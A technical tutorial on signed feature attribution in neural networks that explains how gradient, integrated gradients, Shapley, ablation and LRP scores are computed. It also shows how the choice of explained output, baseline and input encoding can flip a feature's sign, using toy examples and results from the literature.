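# Positive and Negative Attributions in Neural Networks: Computing, Testing and Reading Signed Scores

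## Signed attributions and how they are computed

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a trained model by assigning each feature of the input a number, called its attribution, for its part in that output. Relative to some reference case, a positive attribution means that the feature raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered the output.

A feature can be a pixel in an image, a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, or a column in a table. The same arithmetic can also score the internal parts of a neural network, such as single neurons or the attention heads of a language model. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this component attribution and distinguish it from feature attribution. They argue that the two fields share their techniques (perturbation,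 gradients and linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they score.

The oldest rule in use comes from economics. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players, which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko later used to explain individual predictions. Gradient maps of image classifiers appeared in 2013, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes a score backwards through the network, layer by layer) in 2015, and gradient × input in 2016. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used set of Shapley-based methods, followed in 2017. Dozens of variants now exist. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort them by the assumptions their users have to make and conclude that no method is free of such assumptions.

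### Output, baseline and completeness

An attribution divides up one number, the explained output f(x), which the user must choose first. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The explained output can be the logit of one class, its probability, or the difference between two logits.

The user also needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify it by the way people assign blame: to call something a cause is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. With a baseline in hand, the most direct measurement is ablation. Replace one feature by its baseline value, leave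 the others alone, rerun the model and see how far the output falls:

effect of removing i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

If the output falls, the feature had been holding it up and the effect is positive. If the output rises, the effect is negative.

Many methods aim at a property called completeness. Writing φᵢ for the attribution of feature i, it requires that

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

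so that the scores account for the whole difference between the output and the output at the baseline. The literature also uses the names summation-to-delta, efficiency and local accuracy for it. The left-hand side is the net attribution. The gross attribution is the sum of the absolute values, |φ₁| + … + |φ_d|, and a small net beside a large gross is the mark of cancellation. Completeness pins down the net, since the right-hand side depends only on the model, the input and the baseline. It puts no ceiling on the gross.

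### Four ways of scoring

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes it for all features. A negative gradient means that slightly increasing the feature would lower the output, not that the feature's current value has lowered it. For example, if xᵢ = −2 and the gradient is −3 in a linear model, the feature raises the output by 6 relative to xᵢ = 0. Gradients are not complete, meaning that they don't generally sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline.

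**Gradient × input** multiplies each feature's value by its gradient, giving the score xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In the example just given, the score is (−2) × (−3) = +6. The scores are complete for a linear model, though not in general. The product extends the slope at the input in a straight line back to zero, so its baseline is zero. For another baseline x′, xᵢ is replaced by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Multiplying by the input can also change which feature ranks highest. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar adds more to future capital in the second investment. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the investments contribute $105,000 and $10,000,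 so the first ranks higher.

Both methods use the slope at only one point, so they can miss a feature's effect when the network's output flattens out, as it often does. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 and stays level from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both zero, even though the feature produced the entire change in output. This example contradicts the common reading of a score near zero, given in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), that the feature did not influence the output.

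**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues get round the flat spot by averaging the gradient along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, at α = 1 the actual input, and in between a blend of the two. In the flattened example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, the full change in the output. Completeness holds in general because the terms under the integral, summed over all the inputs, equal the rate at which the output changes as α grows. Adding up that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 50 points were enough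 to come within 5% on their networks. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic. If the scores do not add up to f(x) − f(x′), the average should use more points.

**The Shapley value.** Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output moves at each step. The result depends on the order, so do it for every possible order and average. As a formula,

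φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the output with the features in S at their actual values and the rest at baseline. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In any one order the steps add up to f(x) − f(x′), hence the averages do too, and the Shapley value is complete. The price is computing time. There are 2^d sets to evaluate, which Sarpong and Commey put out of reach beyond about 20 features, so software samples orders or uses shortcuts. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, also handles absence differently: its v(S) is the model's expected output given the features in S.

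### Plus nine and minus seven

Suppose a toy spam filter scores a message as

f = 3 · (number of links) − 7 · (known sender)

where "known sender" is 1 if the address is in the recipient's contacts and 0 otherwise. A message with three links from a known sender scores 9 − 7 = 2. The baseline is a message with no links from a stranger, which scores 0.

Gradient × input gives the links 3 × 3 = +9 and the known sender −7 × 1 = −7. Integrated gradients give the same values, because the slopes they average along a line are the same everywhere. In either order, adding the links raises the score by 9 and adding the sender lowers it by 7, so the Shapley values are also +9 and −7, as are the ablation scores. The net is 2 and the gross is 16, because two large contributions nearly cancel, which the output alone doesn't show. These values all follow the formula for linear models, the weight times the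 distance from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls the canonical definition. Only the bare gradient gives a different result, 3 and −7.

If the filter clips negative scores to zero, its output becomes ReLU(3 · links − 7 · known sender), and this message still scores 2.

| Method | Linear: links | Linear: sender | Linear: sum | Clipped: links | Clipped: sender | Clipped: sum |
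|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −7 | −4 | 3 | −7 | −4 |
| Gradient × input | 9 | −7 | 2 | 9 | −7 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 | −7 | 2 | 9 | −7 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 9 | −7 | 2 | 5.5 | −3.5 | 2 |
| Ablation | 9 | −7 | 2 | 2 | −7 | −5 |

The Shapley values have changed because the clip affects one of the two orders. Adding the links first takes the score from 0 to 9 and then down to 2. Adding the sender first leaves the score at 0, because the clip removes the −7, and the links then add only 2. Averaging the two orders gives 5.5 for the links and −3.5 for the sender. Net attribution is still 2, but gross attribution has dropped from 16 under the linear filter to 9 under the clipped one, although the message and its score are the same. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the difference between Shapley values and integrated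 gradients geometrically. Shapley orders follow the edges of a box whose opposite corners are the baseline and the input, while integrated gradients follow the diagonal between those corners. In this example, the clip changes the score on the edge route that adds the sender first, but not on the diagonal.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) split an output into the effect each feature has on its own and an interaction, which is the difference between the features' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Here the links alone contribute 9, the known sender alone contributes 0, and the two together contribute 2, so the interaction is −7. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to the sender. The Shapley value splits it equally, and ablation assigns the full −7 to both features, which is why its scores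 miss the total by 7. Deng and colleagues propose that the whole interaction should be assigned exactly once, and only to the features that take part in it. Ablation fails that standard. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both meet it but give different answers, so the standard cannot settle which of them to use.

Gradient × input tracked integrated gradients in this example because, in a ReLU network without constant terms (biases), doubling the input doubles the output, and the slope stays the same as the input is scaled down to zero. This does not hold for networks in general. Sarpong and Commey list gradient × input as complete only for linear models, but it is also complete for these ReLU networks, which follows from a result of Ancona and colleagues. For other models, its total can be far from the output. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works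 through f = x₁ + x₁x₂². At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 the output is 10, but the paper's formulas give gradient × input scores of 10 and 18, which add up to nearly three times the output. Integrated gradients give 4 and 6, and the Shapley value gives 5.5 and 4.5. Both pairs add up to 10, but they rank the two features in opposite orders.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree only when features interact. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) shows that they coincide if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, even if those functions are nonlinear. When features do interact, one score per feature can't fully record how they act together. Ancona and colleagues considered a stricter requirement than completeness, that the scores for every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group. They proved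 that gradient × input, integrated gradients, ablation and two backward-pass rules all meet this requirement if and only if the model behaves linearly.

### Three questions for one number

People use a signed score to answer at least three questions, though one score may not answer all of them: whether the feature changed this output, whether the model relies on the feature, and whether the feature is related in the real world to what the model predicts.

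Ablation comes closest to directly testing whether a feature changed the output for a given input and baseline. Removing the links from the clipped message lowers the score by 2. The links' Shapley value is 5.5, an average of 2 and 9, but removing them never changes the score by 5.5. The direction and size of an effect may also need separate checks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for features inside a language model with the effects of editing those features. Most of the associations were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Scores computed for the individual input still predicted the direction of an effect better than general scores did, but not its size.

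A feature can get an attribution of zero on one input even if the model relies on it across many inputs. A message without links gets zero for links, however heavily the filter weighs them. A feature the model ignores can also get a nonzero score if the method fills in absent features from the statistics of the data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, and the fitted model ignored seven of them. Shapley values based on conditional expectations still gave those seven nonzero scores, because an ignored measurement helps predict the ones the model uses. With a fixed baseline, the seven scored zero. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes the choice between these methods as roughly one between being "true to the data" and "true to the model".

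The toy filter would subtract 7 for a known sender even if contacts sent as much spam as strangers, so the score doesn't show whether contacts actually send less spam. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) built an experiment in which the three questions have different answers. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermark. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 on images where the watermark was unrelated to the animal. Networks trained on the second version stayed near 0.89 on both.

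Clark and colleagues then used five methods, including integrated gradients, to measure how much of the attribution fell on the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation, while the watermark's relation to the class in training explained at most 3%. They took absolute values first, so the result concerns the size of the scores, not their sign. The result also does not show that the scores are wrong about this output, because a watermark changes the pixels and a good model may need it as a suppressor variable, a feature independent of the target that helps remove noise from another feature. But someone looking for a spurious cue would have seen the watermark highlighted in all three sets of networks, although only one set had learned to use it as a clue to the animal.

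## Choosing the output, the baseline and the encoding that give the sign its meaning

A feature's score can change from positive to negative in the same model when the output being explained, the baseline or the numbers that encode the feature's values change.

### Logit or probability

Suppose a classifier has two classes and, without a certain feature, its logits are 2 for the target class and 0 for the other. The feature adds 1 to the target's logit and 3 to the other's, which brings both to 3. The feature's score is +1 when measured on the target's logit. But softmax gives the target a probability of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 without the feature and 0.50 with it, so the score is −0.38 when measured on the probability.

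| Explained output | Without the feature | With the feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Target probability | 0.88 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| Target logit minus mean logit | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Target logit minus rival logit | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The signs disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so one logit alone does not determine the prediction, as *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows how easily this distorts logit scores. In a linear classifier, adding the same amount δ to one feature's weight for every class leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes the feature's score for every class by δ times the feature's value. A large enough δ makes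 any feature with a positive value look like evidence for every class.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, give the general condition for the reversal. They call a feature a weak positive contributor to class y if

1 < exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξ_s)]

Here ξ_y is the feature's contribution to the logit of y, and ξ_s is its contribution to the logit of a rival class s. The expectation E averages over the rivals, weighting each by its share of the probability outside y when the feature is absent. The left inequality means the feature raises y's logit. The theorem is that a weak positive contributor always has a negative attribution for the probability of y.

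The proof is easiest to follow using odds, the target's probability divided by the combined probability of its rivals. Adding the feature multiplies the odds by exp(ξ_y) / E[exp(ξ_s)], which is less than one exactly when the right inequality holds. In the example, this factor is e¹/e³ ≈ 0.14, so the odds fall from 7.4 to 1.

The weights matter when there are more than two classes, because raising the logit of an unlikely rival barely lowers the target's probability. With a third class whose logit the feature doesn't change, the boost of 3 to the first rival reverses the sign only if that rival holds more than about 9% of the probability outside the target.

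The theorem describes how the model itself responds when the feature is removed, assuming the removal is perfect. A negative score of this kind is therefore not an error in the attribution method.

### Why the reversal upsets retraining tests

Cai and colleagues were trying to explain an odd result from ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image and trains a new model on what is left. If accuracy drops sharply, the attribution method is considered good. Many popular methods did no better on this test than deleting pixels at random.

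Cai and colleagues explain this by arguing that deleting pixels from the highest score downwards leaves those with negative scores in place, and these often lie on the object. In a handwritten 7, for instance, they can form a 1. If two classes share a shape, ROAR deletes it from the class where it scores positive and leaves it in the class where it scores negative, so its presence or absence now helps identify the class. Cai and colleagues prove, using a first-order approximation, that the shape then carries more information about the class than it did in the original images.

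Their main remedy is KEAR ("keep and retrain"), which reverses the test by keeping the highest-scoring pixels and deleting the rest, so high accuracy means success. The table gives the accuracy after deleting 90% of the pixels.

| Data set | Random deletion | Integrated gradients, ROAR (lower is better) | Integrated gradients, KEAR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
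| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

Integrated gradients look worse than chance on all three data sets under ROAR, but better than chance on all three under KEAR. KEAR also ranks integrated gradients above plain gradients and above gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, the order Cai and colleagues expected from theory. But these results could also arise because the outline of the deleted area depends on the class whose output the scores explain, so a retrained model could learn the class from the outline.

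A second remedy keeps ROAR's order of deletion but ranks pixels by absolute value, so it also removes strongly negative ones. Cai and colleagues tested a version that needs less computation because it retrains only the model's last layer. On MNIST, accuracy fell to 11.4% with integrated gradients and 32.9% with random deletion. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 19.7% and 19.1%, so the scores gave no advantage over random deletion.

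The method also failed on one large model, the transformer Swin-T. The test deleted 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images and retrained only the last layer. A ResNet-50 reached 24.7% accuracy when the pixels kept were those that integrated gradients ranked highest, and 13.0% when they were random. Swin-T reached 9.9% and 8.0%. Cai and colleagues suspect that the path from the baseline has long flat stretches, or that interacting features cancel. They illustrate cancellation with f = (x₁ − x₂)², where moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both features a score of zero, and suggest averaging over several paths. Averaging may help on Swin-T, but it cannot help in their example, because the output is zero at both ends and any complete method that treats the two features alike must give each of them zero.

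### Subtracting the mean, or subtracting a rival

Subtracting the mean contribution over all classes is a common way to make logit scores agree with softmax. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) recommends this for DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through the network. In the two-class example, the contributions of 1 and 3 have a mean of 2, so the target gets −1 and the rival gets +1, and these signs match the changes in probability.

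However, the mean gives every class the same weight, so with many classes, subtracting it barely corrects the target's score. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the feature adds 1 to the target's logit, 3 to the logit of the only other likely class and nothing to the other 998. The mean is 0.004, so the target's score only drops from +1 to +0.996, even though the feature lowers the target's probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found this in a classifier of 200 bird species, where heatmaps with the mean subtracted looked almost identical to plain logit heatmaps.

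Subtracting the mean also removes any contribution that all the classes share. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that a neuron contributing equally to all the logits has no effect after softmax, so its score becomes zero. This is correct when the question is which species a bird belongs to, but the subtraction also removes evidence that the network has detected a bird at all.

The other common fix is to explain the target's logit minus a chosen rival's. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies this to human-recognisable concepts inside a network, where a positive score means that the concept favours the target over the rival. With only two classes, the sign always agrees with the change in probability. But the difference doesn't show which logit changed. A score of −2 can mean that the feature added 1 to the target's logit and 3 to the rival's, or that it subtracted 2 from the target's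 and left the rival's unchanged.

A logit difference also leaves out every class except the two it compares. If the top two classes are each compared with the other, their heatmaps are exact negatives. Wang and Wang show a picture in which a bird's head counts towards the most likely species but more towards the third most likely, and the difference between the top two does not reveal this.

Wang and Wang propose subtracting a weighted average of the rivals' scores from the target's score, using the same weights as in the theorem above but computed with the feature present. They prove that for gradient methods the result is equivalent to explaining the probability p. More precisely, the result is the gradient of the target's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and multiplying it by p(1 − p) gives the gradient of p. That factor is close to zero when the model is nearly certain, so probability scores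 shrink for confident predictions. Log-odds scores have the same sign but don't shrink in this way.

DeepLIFT's developers preferred logits for a similar reason. In their example, one feature alone pushes a probability almost to 1 and gets a score of 0.5. When a second feature does the same, each gets 0.25, although the first feature contributes as much to the logit as before.

Eriksson and colleagues tested the weighted scores on bird images for which the network gave its second choice a probability above 0.1. On average, the second choice held 28.8% of the top two classes' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the areas with negative scores for the second choice, which should have lowered its share. The share rose to 40.2% with logit scores and fell to 19.9% with weighted scores. Some of the rise may have occurred because blurring removes information and so moves the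 two probabilities closer together, but that effect cannot explain the fall.

The choice of output should depend on the question. The logit suits questions about how much support the network has built up for a class, a logit difference suits questions about why it chose one class over another, and the probability or log-odds suits questions about why it is confident in a class. It also helps to check which output the software explains. Wang and Wang note that image classifiers in PyTorch usually come without the softmax step, so common attribution tools explain the logit even with methods intended for probabilities.

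### Zero is also a baseline

For f = 2x at x = 0.3, the score relative to a baseline x′ is 2(x − x′). A baseline of 0 gives +0.6 and a baseline of 0.5 gives −0.4. Both are correct, because 0.3 produces more output than 0 would and less than 0.5 would.

With a fixed baseline, a feature at its baseline value scores zero, as links did in a message that had none. Gradient × input gives every input of zero a score of zero, however steep the gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal but gets no share of a high predicted risk when the baseline is all zeros. In images, a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, even when they make up the object.

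The position of zero is often just a preprocessing choice. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They adjusted the constant terms in its first layer to make a second network that takes values from −1 to 0. The two networks make identical predictions and have identical gradients, but gradient × input produces different heatmaps. In the first encoding, the black background is 0 and scores zero. In the second, the background is −1, and the white strokes of the digit are 0 and score zero. The score of a grey pixel at 0.3 in the first encoding, with gradient g, changes from 0.3g to −0.7g. The scores of all pixels between black and white change sign in the same way.

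Standardising the inputs, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, has a similar effect. Suppose x has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The value 0.3 becomes −1, the model becomes f = 1 + 0.4z in terms of the standardised input z, and gradient × input gives −0.4, the same score as with a baseline of 0.5. Subtracting the mean makes the average input the baseline, even if the user never chose one. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the score, because it also multiplies the gradient by the same amount.

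Yes-or-no features have the same problem. The toy spam filter subtracted 7 for a known sender. If a column for "unknown sender" replaces the one for "known sender", the same filter is

f = 3 · (number of links) + 7 · (unknown sender) − 7

With a baseline of zeros, the score for the sender changes from −7 to 0 when the message is from a contact, and from 0 to +7 when it is from a stranger. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) report in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that SHAP scores also depend on how the data represent a feature.

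The safeguard is to choose the baseline in the original units and preprocess it the same way as the input. Kindermans and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave both digit networks the same heatmap when the baseline was a black image, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data. The heatmaps differed when the baseline was a vector of zeros. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant, the pattern showed up in the heatmaps even with the black baseline, which was still a uniform image. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline too would have kept every score the same.

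### Picking a baseline

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several baselines for images, and each has a drawback. A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. The image farthest from the input differs from it at every pixel, but it contains a lot of information about the input and so represents missing information poorly. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, and those pixels then score close to zero.

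The average input can be unrealistic too. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the mean state of a physical system may never occur. For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) rejects the zero vector because it may have an unintended meaning to the network, and the mean because it is biased towards the more common class. It instead compares tumour slides with patches from tumour-free slides, so a positive score means "more like tumour than this healthy tissue".

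Another option is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, a method called expected gradients. This makes the result less dependent on any single baseline, but it can hide differences in sign. For f = 2x at x = 0.3, if half the baselines are 0 and half are 1, the individual scores are +0.6 and −1.4. Their average is −0.4, even though half of the baselines give a positive score.

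Benchmarks cannot settle the choice of baseline, because they need one too. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that on 500 ImageNet images, the benchmark score of integrated gradients rose from 0.156 with a zero image as the baseline to 0.304 with a blurred one. But such tests delete pixels and must put other values in their place. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for a linear model, the best-scoring methods depend on these replacement values. Zeros favour gradient × input and integrated gradients, among others, while random noise favours different methods.

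A good baseline is a case that the user can describe in words and wants to compare with, such as a typical patient or healthy tissue. If two baselines are equally defensible, the user should compute the scores with both. A feature whose score changes sign between them has no single direction to report.

### Evidence from what is absent

A classifier can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. It might recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture shows no spaniel's snout. Ordinary attribution cannot reveal this, because the picture contains no spaniel's snout to score. It misses the role of inactive features inside language models for the same reason.

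In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. To find such concepts, they use non-target attribution, which computes attributions for an output other than the correct one. For example, they compute attributions for the "Irish setter" output on pictures of other classes, such as spaniels. If a spaniel's snout lowers the "Irish setter" output, the snout gets a negative score.

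The first test used a small hand-built network for which the correct answer was known. One of its outputs responds to left-to-right motion and subtracts right-to-left motion. Integrated gradients on a left-to-right sequence showed only the motion that was present. On a sequence with both directions, the right-to-left motion received a negative score. The second test used a small network trained on 20,000 images of scattered red and blue pixels, where half of the images also contained one green pixel. For the output meaning "no green pixel", ordinary attribution highlighted the red and blue pixels, which carry no information about the class. Non-target attribution gave the green pixel a negative score.

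Hesse and colleagues measured inhibition directly in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The drop from random to least-activating patches was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19 and in 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50.

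Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that the images which inhibit a neuron most may mean little to the network, because ReLU discards negative activations. Pasting the patch into strongly activating images, as Hesse and colleagues did, also answers part of this objection, because there is then a positive activation for the patch to suppress.

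The effect on predictions was smaller than it first appeared. Pasting in eight of the least activating patches changed 84% of ResNet-50's correct predictions, against 8% for random patches. But the least activating patches can also add evidence for other classes. When Hesse and colleagues allowed only changes that raised no neuron's activation, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%.

Their last experiment shows why removing a bias might require the second output. They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case had a colourful patch and no malignant case did. Existing methods discourage networks from relying on the patch by penalising its attribution for the benign output. Hesse and colleagues added the same penalty for the malignant output.

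| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant cases only |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on the benign output | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both outputs | 81% | 59% |

With the penalty on the benign output alone, the networks still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy, and they recognised only 17% of malignant cases that had a patch. The second penalty raised that share to 43%, but the drop to 59% shows that the patch still had a considerable influence. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the second penalty removed the bias, because a network trained without the patches also achieved 81%. However, they chose the strength of the penalty by its results on unbiased data.

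They also warn that a negative non-target score does not prove by itself that a neuron encodes an absence. Attribution methods are noisy, and the interpretation depends on the assumption that whatever would replace the concept carries no information about the class. This caution matters for their own measurements, where the total negative attribution already averaged 927 on malignant photographs without any patch and rose to 1,469 with one. The drop in the output from −0.06 to −0.73 when they added the patch is stronger evidence.

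## Rules that discard, reweight or redefine negative contributions

Another family of methods sends a score backwards through the network in a single pass, as gradient computation does, but changes the rule for passing it through each layer. Most of these changes affect the treatment of negative contributions, often to produce cleaner heatmaps. The sign of a score then depends on the rule as well as on the output and the baseline.

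### Zeroing negative signals

In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes on the signal r from the layer above only if its activation h was positive. Two early visualisation methods use different conditions.

| Method | Passes r on if | h = 2, r = −1 | h = 0, r = 4 | h = 3, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | h > 0 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvolutional network | r > 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | h > 0 and r > 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

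*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a deconvolutional network to show which pattern in an image activated a chosen feature. The network runs the layers in reverse, undoing the pooling, zeroing negative values and applying the transposed filters. It zeroes negative values because activations in a ReLU network are never negative, so a valid reconstruction should not be negative either. But the pattern that activates a feature may not be the one that decides the class. In one of the paper's photographs, the strongest feature responded to the lettering on a car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

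Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) as a variant that would work on a wider range of networks, including their own, which had no pooling layers. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that the method blocks negative signals because they lower the activation the user wants to visualise.

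Guided Backpropagation hides some positive contributions as well as inhibition. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains, for a variant of the method, that a pixel stands out only if a path of active neurons and positive derivatives connects it to the output. A pixel that raises the output by suppressing a neuron that lowers it therefore disappears too. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of +1 at x = 0.5, but the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so Guided Backpropagation gives x a score of zero. Some negative scores can still appear in the final heatmap, because the backward pass applies the first layer's weights after the last ReLU.

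Grad-CAM, a popular method from 2017, zeroes negative values only once, at the end. It works on the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the last convolutional layer:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

where wₖ is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to Aₖ, averaged over all positions. The reason for the ReLU is that users are looking for regions that support the class, and negative regions probably belong to other objects. However, a position where two feature maps contribute +5 and −7 then looks the same as one with no evidence at all. Leaving out the final ReLU brings the negative regions back. Guided Backpropagation offers no such remedy, because it discards signals throughout the network.

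### Dividing up a neuron's relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the explained output as the relevance of the output neuron. It then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j, its contribution to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The simplest rule gives each input a share of j's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to its contribution:

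Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ

These shares add up to Rⱼ, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above.

In a ReLU network without biases, this rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. Suppose Rⱼ equals aⱼ times the gradient ∂f/∂aⱼ, as it does at the output. For an active neuron, Σᵢ zᵢⱼ equals aⱼ, so dividing Rⱼ by it leaves the gradient. Neuron i then receives aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ∂f/∂aⱼ, which is its activation times its gradient. The same step works in every layer down to the input.

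The sum in the denominator can be close to zero. LRP-ε therefore adds a small constant ε to it, called a stabiliser. LRP-αβ avoids the problem by dividing positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

Here z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁻ is the same for negative contributions. Each fraction sums to one across the inputs, so the total relevance is (α − β)Rⱼ, and setting α − β = 1 preserves it. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. A newer rule, LRP-γ, replaces each z in the proportional rule with z + γz⁺. It equals the proportional rule at γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

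The table shows how each rule treats a neuron with relevance 2 and contributions of +6 and −4.

| Rule | Share of the +6 input | Share of the −4 input | Net | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, no stabiliser | +6 | −4 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | +4.8 | −3.2 | 1.6 | 8 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | +3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | +4 | −2 | 2 | 6 |

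In LRP-αβ, the ratio of positive to negative relevance depends on the user's choice of α and β rather than on the network. If a neuron has relevance 5.99 and its two inputs contribute +6 and −0.01, then setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives the inputs scores of +11.98 and −5.99. The second input's score is half as large as the first's, even though the second input barely affects the neuron.

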